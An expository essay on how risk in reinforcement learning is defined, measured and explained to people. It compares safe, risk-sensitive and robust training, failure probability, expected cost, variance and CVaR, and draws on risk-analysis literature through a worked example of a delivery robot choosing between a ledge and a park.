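# Explaining risk in reinforcement learning to people

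## What does it mean to explain risk, and how does that differ from guarding against it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a numerical score for the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, vehicles and the treatment of intensive-care patients, and in several of these a bad decision can injure somebody. Explaining risk means telling a person why a situation, action or outcome in such a system counts as dangerous. This differs from making the agent careful, though people easily confuse the two.

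### A robot, a ledge and a long way round

A delivery robot, for example, might have to cross a hillside by either a short path along a ledge or a longer one through a park. Its *state* is everything it registers at a given moment, such as its position, its heading and whether the ground is wet. Its *actions* are continuing, turning and stopping. After each action it receives a *reward*, which is a number set by the engineers. They chose a positive number for delivering a parcel, a small deduction for lost time and a large deduction for a fall. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

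The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The same policy can bring quite different returns, since the ground may hold on one trip and crumble on the next. The *value* of a state is the expected return from it, averaged over all the ways things may go. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the main difficulty as a trade-off between a good reward now and the chance of moving into a state from which no good rewards can follow. The ledge is an example of such a state.

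Because the value is an average over possible outcomes, the ledge may have the higher value if falls are rare and the shortcut saves enough time. A robot that maximises value will then take the ledge, which is correct by its own standard, and will occasionally fall. The value includes the possible fall, but it is a single number, so nobody can tell from it that a fall is possible.

### Three ways to make the robot careful

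Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in use. In the usual set-up, the robot receives a cost signal as well as the reward, for instance whenever it comes too near the ledge, and the engineers limit the average cost a policy may incur. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that such a limit gives only a statistical guarantee and does not rule out individual violations. A robot can therefore satisfy its safety constraint and still sometimes go over the ledge. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of limit from a rule that must hold at every step, and also from a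 limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe states.

*Risk-sensitive* training changes what the robot maximises. A policy that does well on average may be highly unreliable. *R2L* (2025) gives this as the reason for replacing the average return with a measure that accounts for the spread of outcomes, such as the average over the worst share of them. Some of these measures favour rare lucky outcomes, so risk-sensitive training can also teach the robot to gamble rather than to be cautious.

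*Robust* training deals with ignorance about the world. If nobody knows how often the ledge crumbles, the engineers write down a range of plausible probabilities and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance within that range. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this objective. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Kushwaha and colleagues treat robust and safe reinforcement learning as different problems, one about uncertainty and the other about explicit constraints, but the older classification by García and Fernández that they reproduce lists worst-case criteria as a kind of safe reinforcement learning.

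Suppose that an engineer trains one robot by each method and all of them go through the park. Their paths may match exactly, so an onlooker cannot tell which robot is keeping a cost under its limit, which is avoiding a bad tail of outcomes, and which trained for a ledge that crumbles more easily than the real one. Each method produces a policy, which contains no statement about the ledge. The closest thing to such a statement is a number that some safe-learning algorithms produce for each constraint as a by-product. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as a sign of how much reward the agent sacrifices to keep the cost down. But that number covers the whole task and does not single out the ledge.

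Guarding against risk can make a policy harder to explain. When several constraints apply at once, the best policy may have to choose between actions at random to meet them all exactly, a result Kushwaha and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Grand-Clément worries that random choice hands part of the decision to a random number generator, and asks how anyone would explain that to practitioners, such as those in healthcare.

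### The gap in 2021, and since

Davoodi and Komeili (2021) wrote in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* that research on safe reinforcement learning builds agents that are robust to risk but does not try to explain the risk in terms people can understand. They also thought that research on explaining agents usually overlooked risk. To address this, their method identifies the features of the current situation that raise or lower risk.

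*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews over 250 papers with a cut-off of 2024, offers a check on how much has changed. It sorts methods by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and by how they do it, with no heading for risk. Davoodi and Komeili's paper appears under "Others", alongside one work from 2009. Elsewhere, risk comes up only in passing. Stefik and colleagues compare an agent's course with an alternative by the types of risk in each, and a handful of works report the probability of reaching certain kinds of state. Saulières's list of what the field needs includes better comparisons, metrics, user studies and interfaces, but has no item for risk.

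This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because a classification built on targets and techniques would have no category for risk however many papers dealt with it, and this one leaves out anything after 2024. Researchers working on the problem provide more direct evidence. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) found no existing method that explicitly explained how an agent keeps or breaks its safety constraints. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) still describe the field as mostly explaining why an agent's decisions are good for reward, rather than why some actions are dangerous. Both teams were introducing their own methods, so they had good reason to make the gap look wide, and those methods have since narrowed it. Davoodi and Komeili's 2021 complaint seems to have been fair when they made it and for some years afterwards,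 but it has recently started to become outdated.

### Careful and opaque, reckless and explained

The two aims come apart in practice, in both directions.

Rieder and colleagues work with *shields*, components outside the agent that block actions whose probability of leading to failure exceeds a set limit. A shield can carry a formal guarantee, at least relative to the model of the environment from which engineers computed it. But it is typically a large lookup table of permitted actions for each state, and it doesn't record why an action is missing. If the agent is a neural network that nobody can read either, the operator has to trust two opaque components. For example, if a shielded robot always stops short of a ledge, nobody on site can tell whether the cause is loose gravel, wind or a mistake in the map.

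Davoodi and Komeili's work on a simulated two-legged walker shows the reverse case, in which risk is explained but not reduced. They trained the walker only briefly and labelled it "Bad". For each moment of a run, they worked out which changes in its posture and movement would bring it closer to a fall. The answer stayed much the same through most of the run, and they concluded that the walker's posture made a backwards fall likely. However, the run did not end in a fall, and they inferred the direction themselves from the angles of the hip joints, without testing whether other people would do the same. The diagnosis is still plausible, but it did not make the walker any steadier.

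Shefin and colleagues might object to such a sharp distinction between explaining risk and guarding against it, since they argue that safety is a product of explainability. In their own work, though, the explanation shows a developer where the policy is vulnerable, and the developer then adds a shield or a safer backup policy. The explanation is useful because it helps the developer decide where to put these safeguards, but the robot would remain unsafe if the developer never added them.

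### What an explanation of risk can be about

An operator might ask why a robot never takes the ledge. One possible answer is that the path is narrow and loose after rain, and a robot that slips there cannot recover. This answer describes a *hazard in the environment*, which exists whether or not a robot ever goes there. Davoodi and Komeili explain this kind of risk. Their model describes the environment, so it can be used for any agent in it. They also applied it to hospital records of patients with sepsis, where human clinicians made the decisions.

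A different answer would be that the robot learned in training to expect a high safety cost from stepping onto the ledge. This is a claim about the *agent's estimate*, and it can be true even if the ledge is now safe, for instance because workers put up a railing after training ended. The *risk critic* of Shefin and colleagues, a learned function that estimates the future safety cost of taking an action in a state, also gives an estimate, though not necessarily the agent's own. They train the critic separately, for a finished policy and without looking inside it. It therefore estimates how risky the agent's behaviour is, but the agent may never have computed such an estimate when it chose its action.

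Another possible answer is that the ledge's risk exceeds a limit somebody set, which is a claim about a *safety rule*. In Rieder and colleagues' scheme, the user chooses a threshold, and an action counts as unsafe when its computed risk is above it. If the user raises the threshold far enough, the same action in the same spot counts as safe, even though the hillside hasn't changed.

Confusing the hazard, the robot's estimate of it, and the rule that guards against it can mislead people in several ways. Staff who mistake the rule for the hazard will keep believing the ledge is dangerous long after its repair, because the robot still avoids it. Worse, they may assume the park is safe because the robot has no rule about ice there. The robot's estimate also misrepresents the hazard whenever its training was biased, and robust training is biased by design. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises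 worst-case analysis as overly pessimistic because it assumes an environment that works against the agent. A robustly trained robot's estimate of the danger at the ledge partly reflects that assumption, so anyone who treats it as a measurement of the ledge will overstate the danger. A barely trained robot may instead underestimate the danger because it has never been to the ledge.

People can also mistake an explanation of the hazard for an explanation of the agent. A geologist's correct account of the ledge does not show why the robot avoided it. The robot may keep away because its radio signal is poor on that side of the hill, in which case it will go there once someone installs a better mast. Someone who relied on the geology to explain the robot's behavior would not expect this change.

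Nobody can measure the hazard directly. Davoodi and Komeili count a state as hopeless when no known course of action escapes from it, so the result depends on what their records contain, and Rieder and colleagues compute risks from a simplified model of the world. The estimate also depends on what the agent is assumed to do after the action. Rieder and colleagues assume that it takes the safest available action at every later step, whereas Shefin and colleagues use a critic that estimates risk as if the agent follows its usual policy. If a clumsy robot steps onto a ledge, Rieder's calculation could therefore give a low risk and Shefin's a high one, without either being mistaken.

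### Kinds of explanation, and who asks for them

A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot turned off at this corner. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, for instance that the robot keeps off ledges in wet weather and uses them otherwise. Davoodi and Komeili chose local explanations because a model that is very complex overall may be simple near a single decision. However, an explanation of one corner may not hold at the next. Other explanations fall between the two and cover a sequence of events, such as the five moves that took the robot from a safe path to a place it could not leave. Many dangers build up this way, but Saulières counts only 13 works that explain sequences, compared with 176 on policies and 90 on single actions.

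Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are readable by design because their policy is a short list of rules or a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action). *Post-hoc* explanations are produced after training and leave the opaque agent in place. They often use a simpler model fitted to imitate the agent. Davoodi and Komeili share the common view that readable models usually perform worse, but Saulières reports a counterexample in which decision trees performed well compared with a neural network and were easier to interpret in a user study. The concern with post-hoc explanations is *fidelity*, or how closely they match what the agent does or computes.

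A policy can be readable by design and still not explain risk. The rule "If the ground is wet, turn left" is easy to read but does not mention the ledge. Someone who reads the robot's entire policy in this form will know what it does in every state but may still not know what it is avoiding. Rieder and colleagues make much the same point about earlier decision trees for policies, which in their view explain the actions but leave out the safety aspect.

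Developers want explanations so they can find and fix faults. For that they mostly need the agent's estimate of the risk, which they can compare with the actual hazard. Saulières describes four visual interfaces built to help experts with debugging, so Shefin and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they complain that existing methods concentrate on winning end-users' trust and neglect what developers could do with an explanation. Operators have less time. They must judge whether the agent is malfunctioning and whether to step in, so when a robot refuses an order, they need to know quickly whether a rule stopped it and which one.

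The people the robot may hurt, such as someone who walks to work below the ledge, did not choose the robot and cannot switch it off. A critic's output is of little use to them. They would more reasonably ask what could come down the slope, who decided how much risk was acceptable, and why. Saulières includes lay people, along with developers and domain experts, among the end-users researchers should consult. But only 55 of the 238 papers that the survey places squarely within the field included a user study, so most claims about what a passer-by or a patient would understand are still guesses by the people who built the method.

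## What exactly does an agent measure when it treats something as risky?

Researchers use the word "risk" for several different quantities, and a route can do badly on one and well on another. Suppose the delivery robot's short route along the ledge brings a return of 10 on 95% of trips and −50 on the other 5%, when the robot falls. The long route through the park always brings 7. The ledge route's average return is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7, so the two routes have the same value, and a robot that maximises value would not prefer either.

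A measure of risk has to put a number on what people care about. For a robot, that could be how often it falls, how much safety cost it accumulates, how widely its returns vary, or how bad its worst trips are.

### The probability of failure

Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state. He contrasted this with the usual practice, which mostly equated risk with the variance of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, used the same definition but wrote of "error states", meaning states that are undesirable or dangerous to enter. If $F$ is the set of failure states, the failure probability of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

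$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = P(\text{the agent ever reaches } F \mid \text{it starts in } s \text{ and follows } \pi).$$

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) set the probability of failure at 1 in a failure state and 0 in a state where the task has ended normally. In any other state, it depends on the actions the policy selects and equals the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. If a robot on the ledge has a 10% chance of sliding onto a loose shelf, and half the robots on the shelf go over, the failure probability on the ledge is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

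A robot resting on a shelf has not fallen, so a check of its present state would find nothing wrong. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the states where there is no violation from the smaller set of states from which a given policy never reaches one. The shelf is only in the larger set, because the robot could still fall under its current policy. If no policy could get the robot off safely, the shelf would also be a dead end, and the probability of failure would be 1 whatever the robot did.

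Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, rewrite the failure probability as an expected cost, so that ordinary learning algorithms can handle it. The cost is 1 the first time the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. The total for one trip is 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it did not, and the average total over many trips is the failure probability. To count only the first failure, they add a flag to the state that records whether the trip has been safe so far.

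A risk estimate can be read as the probability of a fall only if a late fall counts as much as an early one. Geibel discounted the reward but not the risk. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), however, the risk critic estimates a discounted probability of future failure. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a fall 50 steps ahead counts as about 0.6 of a fall, so the ledge's 5% chance of a fall shrinks to about 3%. Someone who reads that 3% as the actual chance of falling will think the ledge is safer than it is.

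### The same ledge under a better policy

The 5% describes this robot on this ledge. Suppose that a careful robot with the same wheels and sensors would fall on only 1% of crossings, and that no policy could do better. Huh and Yang define this lower figure as the smallest failure probability that any policy can achieve:

$$\rho^{*}(s) = \min_{\pi} \rho^{\pi}(s).$$

If the operator sets a limit of 2%, the ledge is forbidden under the robot's own failure probability but allowed under the smallest achievable one. Huh and Yang point out that the states that are safe under one particular policy always lie inside the set that is safe under the safest policy, so judging a robot by its own behaviour can only be the stricter test. The larger set contains exactly the states from which some policy can keep the failure probability within the limit.

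Four percentage points of the 5% come from the way this robot drives. The other one comes from the ledge, and retraining can't remove it, though a railing or a better robot could. "The ledge is too dangerous" would therefore be a false explanation of the ban unless it added "for this robot".

The comparison also depends on where the calculation starts. At the fork, the safest policy is to go through the park, so the smallest achievable failure probability is 0. It rises to 1% only once the robot is on the ledge, or if the calculation takes the step onto the ledge as given, as it does in Rieder and colleagues' shields. The 1% is an accurate forecast only if something restricts the robot to the safest choices afterwards.

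A robot's own failure probability also changes as it learns. Huh and Yang designed their algorithm so that, if its estimates contain no errors, the set of safe states never shrinks from one round of training to the next. A stretch of hillside can therefore go from unsafe to safe as the robot learns, even if the hill stays the same.

The measured risk also depends on how long the agent is exposed. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts failures within a fixed number of steps, whereas Huh and Yang count them until the task ends. If the robot reaches the ledge at step 40, a calculation that stops at step 30 will give a failure probability of 0. Risk also adds up over repeated trips. If each trip carries an independent 5% chance of a fall, the chance of at least one fall in 20 trips is 64%. Limits on single steps mislead in the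 same way, because a robot that runs a 0.1% risk at each of 50 steps has nearly a 5% chance of failing at some point.

A usable explanation of a 5% risk includes the measure, the policy and the horizon. For example, it could say that this robot, driving as it does now, falls on 5% of crossings, counted from the moment it moves onto the ledge until it reaches the other side. Changing any of the three can change the number, even if the ledge stays the same.

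### Adding up safety costs

Many agents that train under safety constraints never compute a failure probability. They keep a running total of *safety cost*, the signal they receive alongside the reward. Wachi and colleagues describe a limit on the expected total as one of the most popular ways of posing the problem. The total is

$$V_c^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

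where $c$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ is the discount applied at each step and $H$ is the last step counted. It has the same form as the value, with costs in place of rewards, and Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for its popularity, because methods for learning one carry over to the other.

For some purposes, the natural measure is a running total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below what the battery holds until it reaches a charging station. But a limit on the *expected* total still allows individual trips to exceed it. If the battery holds 40 units and the car uses 30 on nine trips out of ten and 60 on the tenth, its average of 33 is within the limit, yet it runs out of charge on one trip in ten. The paper therefore lists a separate kind of constraint, which limits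 the probability that the total exceeds the threshold.

Two robots can have the same expected cost but very different probabilities of failure. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a ditch beside its path. One robot slides in on 5% of its trips and takes 20 steps to climb out, while another enters for a single step on every trip. Both have an expected cost of 1 per trip, but if entering the ditch counts as failure, the first has a 5% chance of failing on each trip and the second always fails. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that people naturally express many safety requirements for robots as probabilities, such as a maximum chance of a collision during one run, and that such limits are not equivalent to limits on expected cumulative cost.

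There is still a connection between the two, and designers use it. A trip that enters the ditch at all contributes at least 1 to the count of steps spent there. Without discounting, then,

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \leq E[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps is below 0.02, the chance of entering the ditch is also below 2%. Wachi and colleagues report that researchers use this inequality because the probability is hard to constrain directly. However, limiting the expected number can be much too strict. A robot with a 1% chance of sliding in for 20 steps has an expected count of 0.2, ten times the limit, although its chance of entering the ditch is half of what the operator would accept. If the robot refuses the path, the correct explanation is that the expected number of unsafe steps was too high, not that the chance of an accident was above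 2%.

The two sides are equal when the first unsafe step ends the trip, because a trip can then include at most one. If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the ledge has an expected cost of 0.05.

### Spread and bad tails

Somebody has to mark certain states or actions as bad before an agent can measure the failure probability or the expected cost. The agent can compute variance and CVaR from the return distribution alone, which means all the returns a choice may bring and how likely each one is.

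Variance measures how far returns typically lie from their average. For a return $G$ it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = E\left[(G - E[G])^2\right].$$

On the ledge, 95% of trips end 3 above the average of 7 and the rest end 57 below it, so the variance is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 3,249 = 171. In the park, the variance is 0. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) argued that many applications need control strategies that take this spread into account, and that the classical alternative, judging each policy by its worst possible outcome, was typically too restrictive. Judged that way, the ledge is equally risky whether the robot falls on one trip in 20 or one in a million, because the worst outcome is −50 in both cases.

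But variance is a poor guide to danger. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so a result far above the average counts as much as one equally far below it. A third route, past a depot, might bring 4 on 95% of trips and 64 on the other 5%, when extra parcels are waiting. Its average is also 7 and its variance is also 171, so a robot trained to avoid variance would avoid the depot as much as the ledge. And a route on which the robot fell every time, always for −50, would have a variance of 0. Variance makes more sense in finance, where, as Wachi and colleagues mention, it is related to the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of profit relative to its fluctuation.

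CVaR, or conditional value at risk, looks only at the bad end. It is the average return over a stated worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, define it through the quantile function $q(u)$, which gives the return below which a share $u$ of outcomes lies:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(u)\,du.$$

Out of 100 typical trips along the ledge, the worst ten are five falls at −50 and five ordinary deliveries at 10, which average −20. In the park, the worst ten trips each earn 7.

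| Measure | Ledge | Park | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Failure probability | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost, at 1 per fall | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the return | 171 | 0 | 171 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −20 | 7 | 4 |

The CVaR figure depends heavily on the share of trips it covers, so "−20" means little to someone who doesn't know it covers the worst 10%. The ledge's CVaR is −50 over the worst 5% of trips, 4 over the worst half, and 7, the average, over all trips.

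A low CVaR also doesn't mean that anything dangerous happened. If a locked gate sometimes delayed the robot for an hour in the park, and the engineers penalized lost time heavily enough, the park's worst 10% could also average −20. CVaR depends on the penalties the engineers choose. If they had set the penalty for a fall at 500 instead of 50, the ledge's CVaR would be −245 and its average −15.5, even though the robot would still fall 5% of the time.

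An agent that optimises CVaR over a whole trip may also seem inconsistent to onlookers because, as Moghimi and Ku explain, its attitude to risk shifts as the trip goes on. Suppose that 5 robots in 100 slip early and lose 50 points but carry on, and that nothing later in the trip matters nearly as much. Those five are certain to finish among the worst ten however their trips continue, so from then on they should maximise their plain average. The other five of the worst ten will come from the remaining 95 robots, so each of those should focus on roughly the worst 5.3% of what may still happen.

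So of two identical robots at the same gate, one may act boldly and the other cautiously because different things happened to them an hour earlier. An explanation that mentions only the gate would miss this reason. Engineers could instead apply the same 10% rule from scratch at every step, but Moghimi and Ku say that this often makes the policy too conservative, and that the result isn't optimal for either the whole trip or a consistent step-by-step measure of risk.

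All of these quantities describe how badly things may go, whereas *criticality* measures how much reward the agent would lose if it chose its next few actions at random.

### Chance and ignorance

So far we have treated the ledge's 5% as known. In practice the agent has to estimate it, usually with a function learned from experience, and the estimate may be wrong.

*Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Chance uncertainty* (aleatoric) comes from randomness in the environment and in the agent's own actions. It is why the return on the ledge is sometimes 10 and sometimes −50, and it would remain even if the engineers knew the ledge perfectly. *Knowledge uncertainty* (epistemic) comes from limited data and appears as a gap between the true return distribution and the estimated one.

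One fall in 20 trips and 100 falls in 2,000 trips both give an estimate of 5%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25% in the first case, and from about 4% to 6% in the second. If the limit is 2%, only the large sample shows that the true rate is above it. Even 20 trips without a fall are compatible with a true failure probability of nearly 14%.

More data narrows the gap, but slowly. Under the conditions Zhang and colleagues study, which include a simulator that engineers can query as often as they like, halving the error in the estimated distribution takes roughly four times as much data. CVaR is especially prone to estimation error because it leaves out most of the data. With 20 trips, a CVaR over the worst 10% uses only two.

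Some definitions of risk measure only how unfamiliar a state is to the agent. García and Fernández restate Geibel's definition, then offer their own, which they call completely different from those in the earlier literature. Their agent keeps a memory of situations it has met and what it did in them. When it enters a new state, it measures the distance to the nearest remembered one. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the risk is 1; otherwise it is 0. They assume that every failure state is unfamiliar, and that the familiar region is safe because the agent started by copying a safe, if mediocre, controller.

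By this definition, a flat meadow that the robot has never crossed has a risk of 1. This is a sensible rule for exploring, since the robot can go back to its old behaviour whenever it strays too far. But the rating would badly mislead people about the meadow unless the explanation added that it was high only because the meadow was new to the robot. Huh and Yang's agent similarly presumes that places it has not visited are probably unsafe until it has gone there and come back.

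The distinction affects what people should do next. They can respond to risk that comes mostly from chance by putting up a railing or sending the robot another way, but if the risk comes mostly from the robot's lack of data, a few supervised trips might show that there was no danger.

### Hazards that learning removes

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to classify hazards. It reviews 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and identifies 178 "risk factors", the dangerous or undesirable features of the environments in which researchers tested their agents.

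A *domain risk* exists when the same action in the same state can turn out better or worse by chance, as when a robot steps on a stone that sometimes gives way. An *exploration risk* is an undesirable outcome of an action that the agent has not yet tried often enough to learn about, such as falling into a hole hidden in long grass. If the hole never moves and the robot's steering is exact, the robot can avoid it after learning where it is, so the hole is only an exploration risk. If the ground around the hole is slippery, the hole is also a domain risk, because the robot could still slide in by chance.

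For 90 of the 178 factors, the only uncertainty was lack of knowledge, and the other 88 also involved chance. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that safer exploration could mitigate roughly half of the risks an agent faces. That seems right for the papers, but we can't infer much from it about hospitals or roads. The researchers who built the test environments decided how random to make them, and 67 of the factors had no real-world consequences because they came from grid worlds, games and the like. No factor whose frequency could be judged occurred less than 1% of the time. Many serious accidents are rarer than that, and a few dozen trial runs reveal the least about them.

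An exploration risk disappears once the robot learns to steer around the hole, but the next robot, or a person walking through the grass, can still fall in. An explanation based on a well-trained robot's failure probability will give the hole a risk of about 0, which is correct for that robot but is no use to people walking there.

The classification is also broader than the ordinary meaning of "risk". By its definition, an action that may pay either 10 or 9 involves a domain risk, because the 9 could have been a 10. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues treat the severity of an outcome separately, in a step that depends on human judgement.

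### Who decides what counts as failure?

Each formula relies on a person to decide whether a fall is bad. Someone specifies which states count as failures when calculating failure probability, and someone sets the cost of each event when calculating expected cost. Variance and CVaR depend on the reward, which someone also chooses. In Geibel's scheme, the user also chooses how much risk is acceptable.

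García and Fernández count a state as a failure if the agent's control ends there with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. This criterion is broad, but it doesn't specify how much damage is enough. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues accept that what counts as a risk factor is partly subjective, and they give designers a list of questions to work through. One is which situations the agent should avoid no matter what, and whether avoiding them is more important than reaching the goal.

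They also grade severity and interference separately, which a single failure state does not. *Severity* is the harm done to the people or things affected, from none to fatal. *Interference* is the damage to the agent's own goal, which ranges from recovering without loss, to recovering with some loss, to losing any chance of success. For example, a robot trapped behind a locked gate fails its mission but hurts nobody, while a robot that knocks stones onto a footpath may kill someone and still deliver its parcel on time.

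Interference can be calculated from the model of the task, since it depends on which states the agent can still reach and with what reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues class severity as external, along with the source of the danger and its target, because these facts about the real problem are lost when engineers turn it into states and rewards. Their example is an agent that leaves broken bottles behind. They rate the severity as low, since someone only has to pick up the glass, but concede that it could be higher if people often used the path. The agent's calculations would be the same in either case. An explanation built only from the agent's numbers therefore cannot show who might get hurt, unless someone has recorded that information separately.

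Researchers have mostly studied failures that affect the agent itself. Of the 178 risk factors, 148 chiefly affected the agent, 20 affected objects or the surroundings, and only 10 affected other people, robots or agents. "Failure" in a research paper therefore quite likely means that the agent lost, crashed or ran out of fuel.

This can reverse the ranking of the two routes. Suppose the engineers list a flat battery as a failure state alongside a fall, and that in cold weather the battery dies on 6% of the longer trips through the park but never on the ledge. The failure probability is now 6% for the park and 5% for the ledge. An operator who sees only those two percentages will send the robot along the ledge, where it could fall onto the footpath, even though a flat battery in the park only means that someone has to fetch it.

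## What does a person need to be told about a risk?

If a flat battery counts as a failure, the park can look worse than the ledge in cold weather, with a failure rate of 6% against 5%, although the robot never falls in the park. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. An operator who sees only the two percentages knows how likely the robot is to fail on each route, but not how it would fail or what the consequences would be.

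### Three questions about a ledge

Kaplan and Garrick write each answer as a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole set:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

In reinforcement learning, a scenario is a sequence of states and actions, such as driving onto the ledge, hitting loose ground and sliding. Its probability depends on the policy and the horizon. Its consequence is what the outcome does to the robot, the parcel and anyone below, which the reward captures only as far as the engineers scored it. The delivery robot slides onto a loose shelf on 10 of every 100 crossings and goes over on half of those. If one of its five falls sends stones onto the footpath, the set looks like this:

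| Scenario | Crossings in 100 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No slide | 90 | Parcel arrives on time |
| Slides onto the shelf, gets back | 5 | Parcel arrives late |
| Goes over, stones stop on the slope | 4 | Robot and parcel wrecked |
| Goes over, stones reach the footpath | 1 | Robot and parcel wrecked, and possibly an injury or death |

People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick found this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. If engineers score an injury at 1,000 and a scratch at 10, a 1% chance of the injury and a certain scratch both have a risk of 10. The value of a state has the same weakness, since it also averages over outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. On the ledge, 10 in 100 crossings cause at least a delay, 5 cause at least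 a wrecked robot, and 1 causes stones to fall on the footpath. A paper on quantitative risk analysis from the Hoover Institution still describes risk with this kind of distribution of outcomes.

They also distinguished risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard to everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is a large risk and crossing it in a liner is a small one. The ledge is the same hazard for a clumsy robot and a careful one, but the clumsy robot faces a greater risk.

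Kaplan and Garrick's most useful example for explanation is a rattlesnake put in a man's mailbox in Los Angeles. The man would have said that reaching into the mailbox was no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They concluded that risk depends on what the observer knows, though two rational observers with the same evidence should reach the same assessment. An explanation of risk therefore has to supply the evidence the listener lacks, which differs between listeners. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to hear what the smoke does to lungs, while someone who knows about the smoke needs only the address. In the ledge example, a geologist may need to hear that the robot's wheels slip on gravel, while the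 robot's engineer may need to hear that there is gravel.

### What a listener can still do

Kaplan and Garrick's three questions suit a decision made once, such as whether to build a plant. A robot decides again at every step, and an operator may be able to intervene between steps. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) that methods designed for single decisions can show which features influenced an action without showing how the action serves the agent's long-term aim, or how the agent expects to handle what follows. For risk, the operator also needs to know when the harm would come, whether anyone can still prevent it and how, what would be lost by choosing the safer option, and how uncertain the estimate is.

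Timing includes the period a figure covers and the warning people get. Writers often leave out the period. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 leaflets and similar aids for patients choosing a treatment, and found that 143 stated which group of people the numbers described, but only 68 stated the time frame. An operator who reads "5 in 100" without a period may take it as a rate per day when it is a rate per crossing. The amount of warning matters too. If the slides happen a minute after the robot passes the gate, an operator who expects trouble at the gate will stop watching just before it starts.

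Failure probability alone doesn't show whether anyone can avoid the harm. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of falling both at the gate, where it can turn round, and halfway along the path, where there is too little room to turn. An operator who sees only the percentage might order it back in both places, and on the narrow stretch the turn itself could make it fall. If the robot reaches a dead end, where no order can prevent a fall, the operator's time is better spent warning people on the footpath. Doctors face much the same problem. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* describes any harm by its nature (including its onset, duration and reversibility), its probability, its importance to the person and the means of preventing or reducing it.

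Kaplan and Garrick already consider what a person gives up by choosing the safer option. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and not even then if the same benefit is available at less risk. An operator who hears that the park is safer, but not that it takes 12 minutes longer, can't judge whether the robot's choice is sensible or overcautious. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, suggest that an agent might explain itself by saying that one action was the fastest but it chose another because it was safer. That explanation identifies the alternative but leaves out how much safer and slower the chosen action was.

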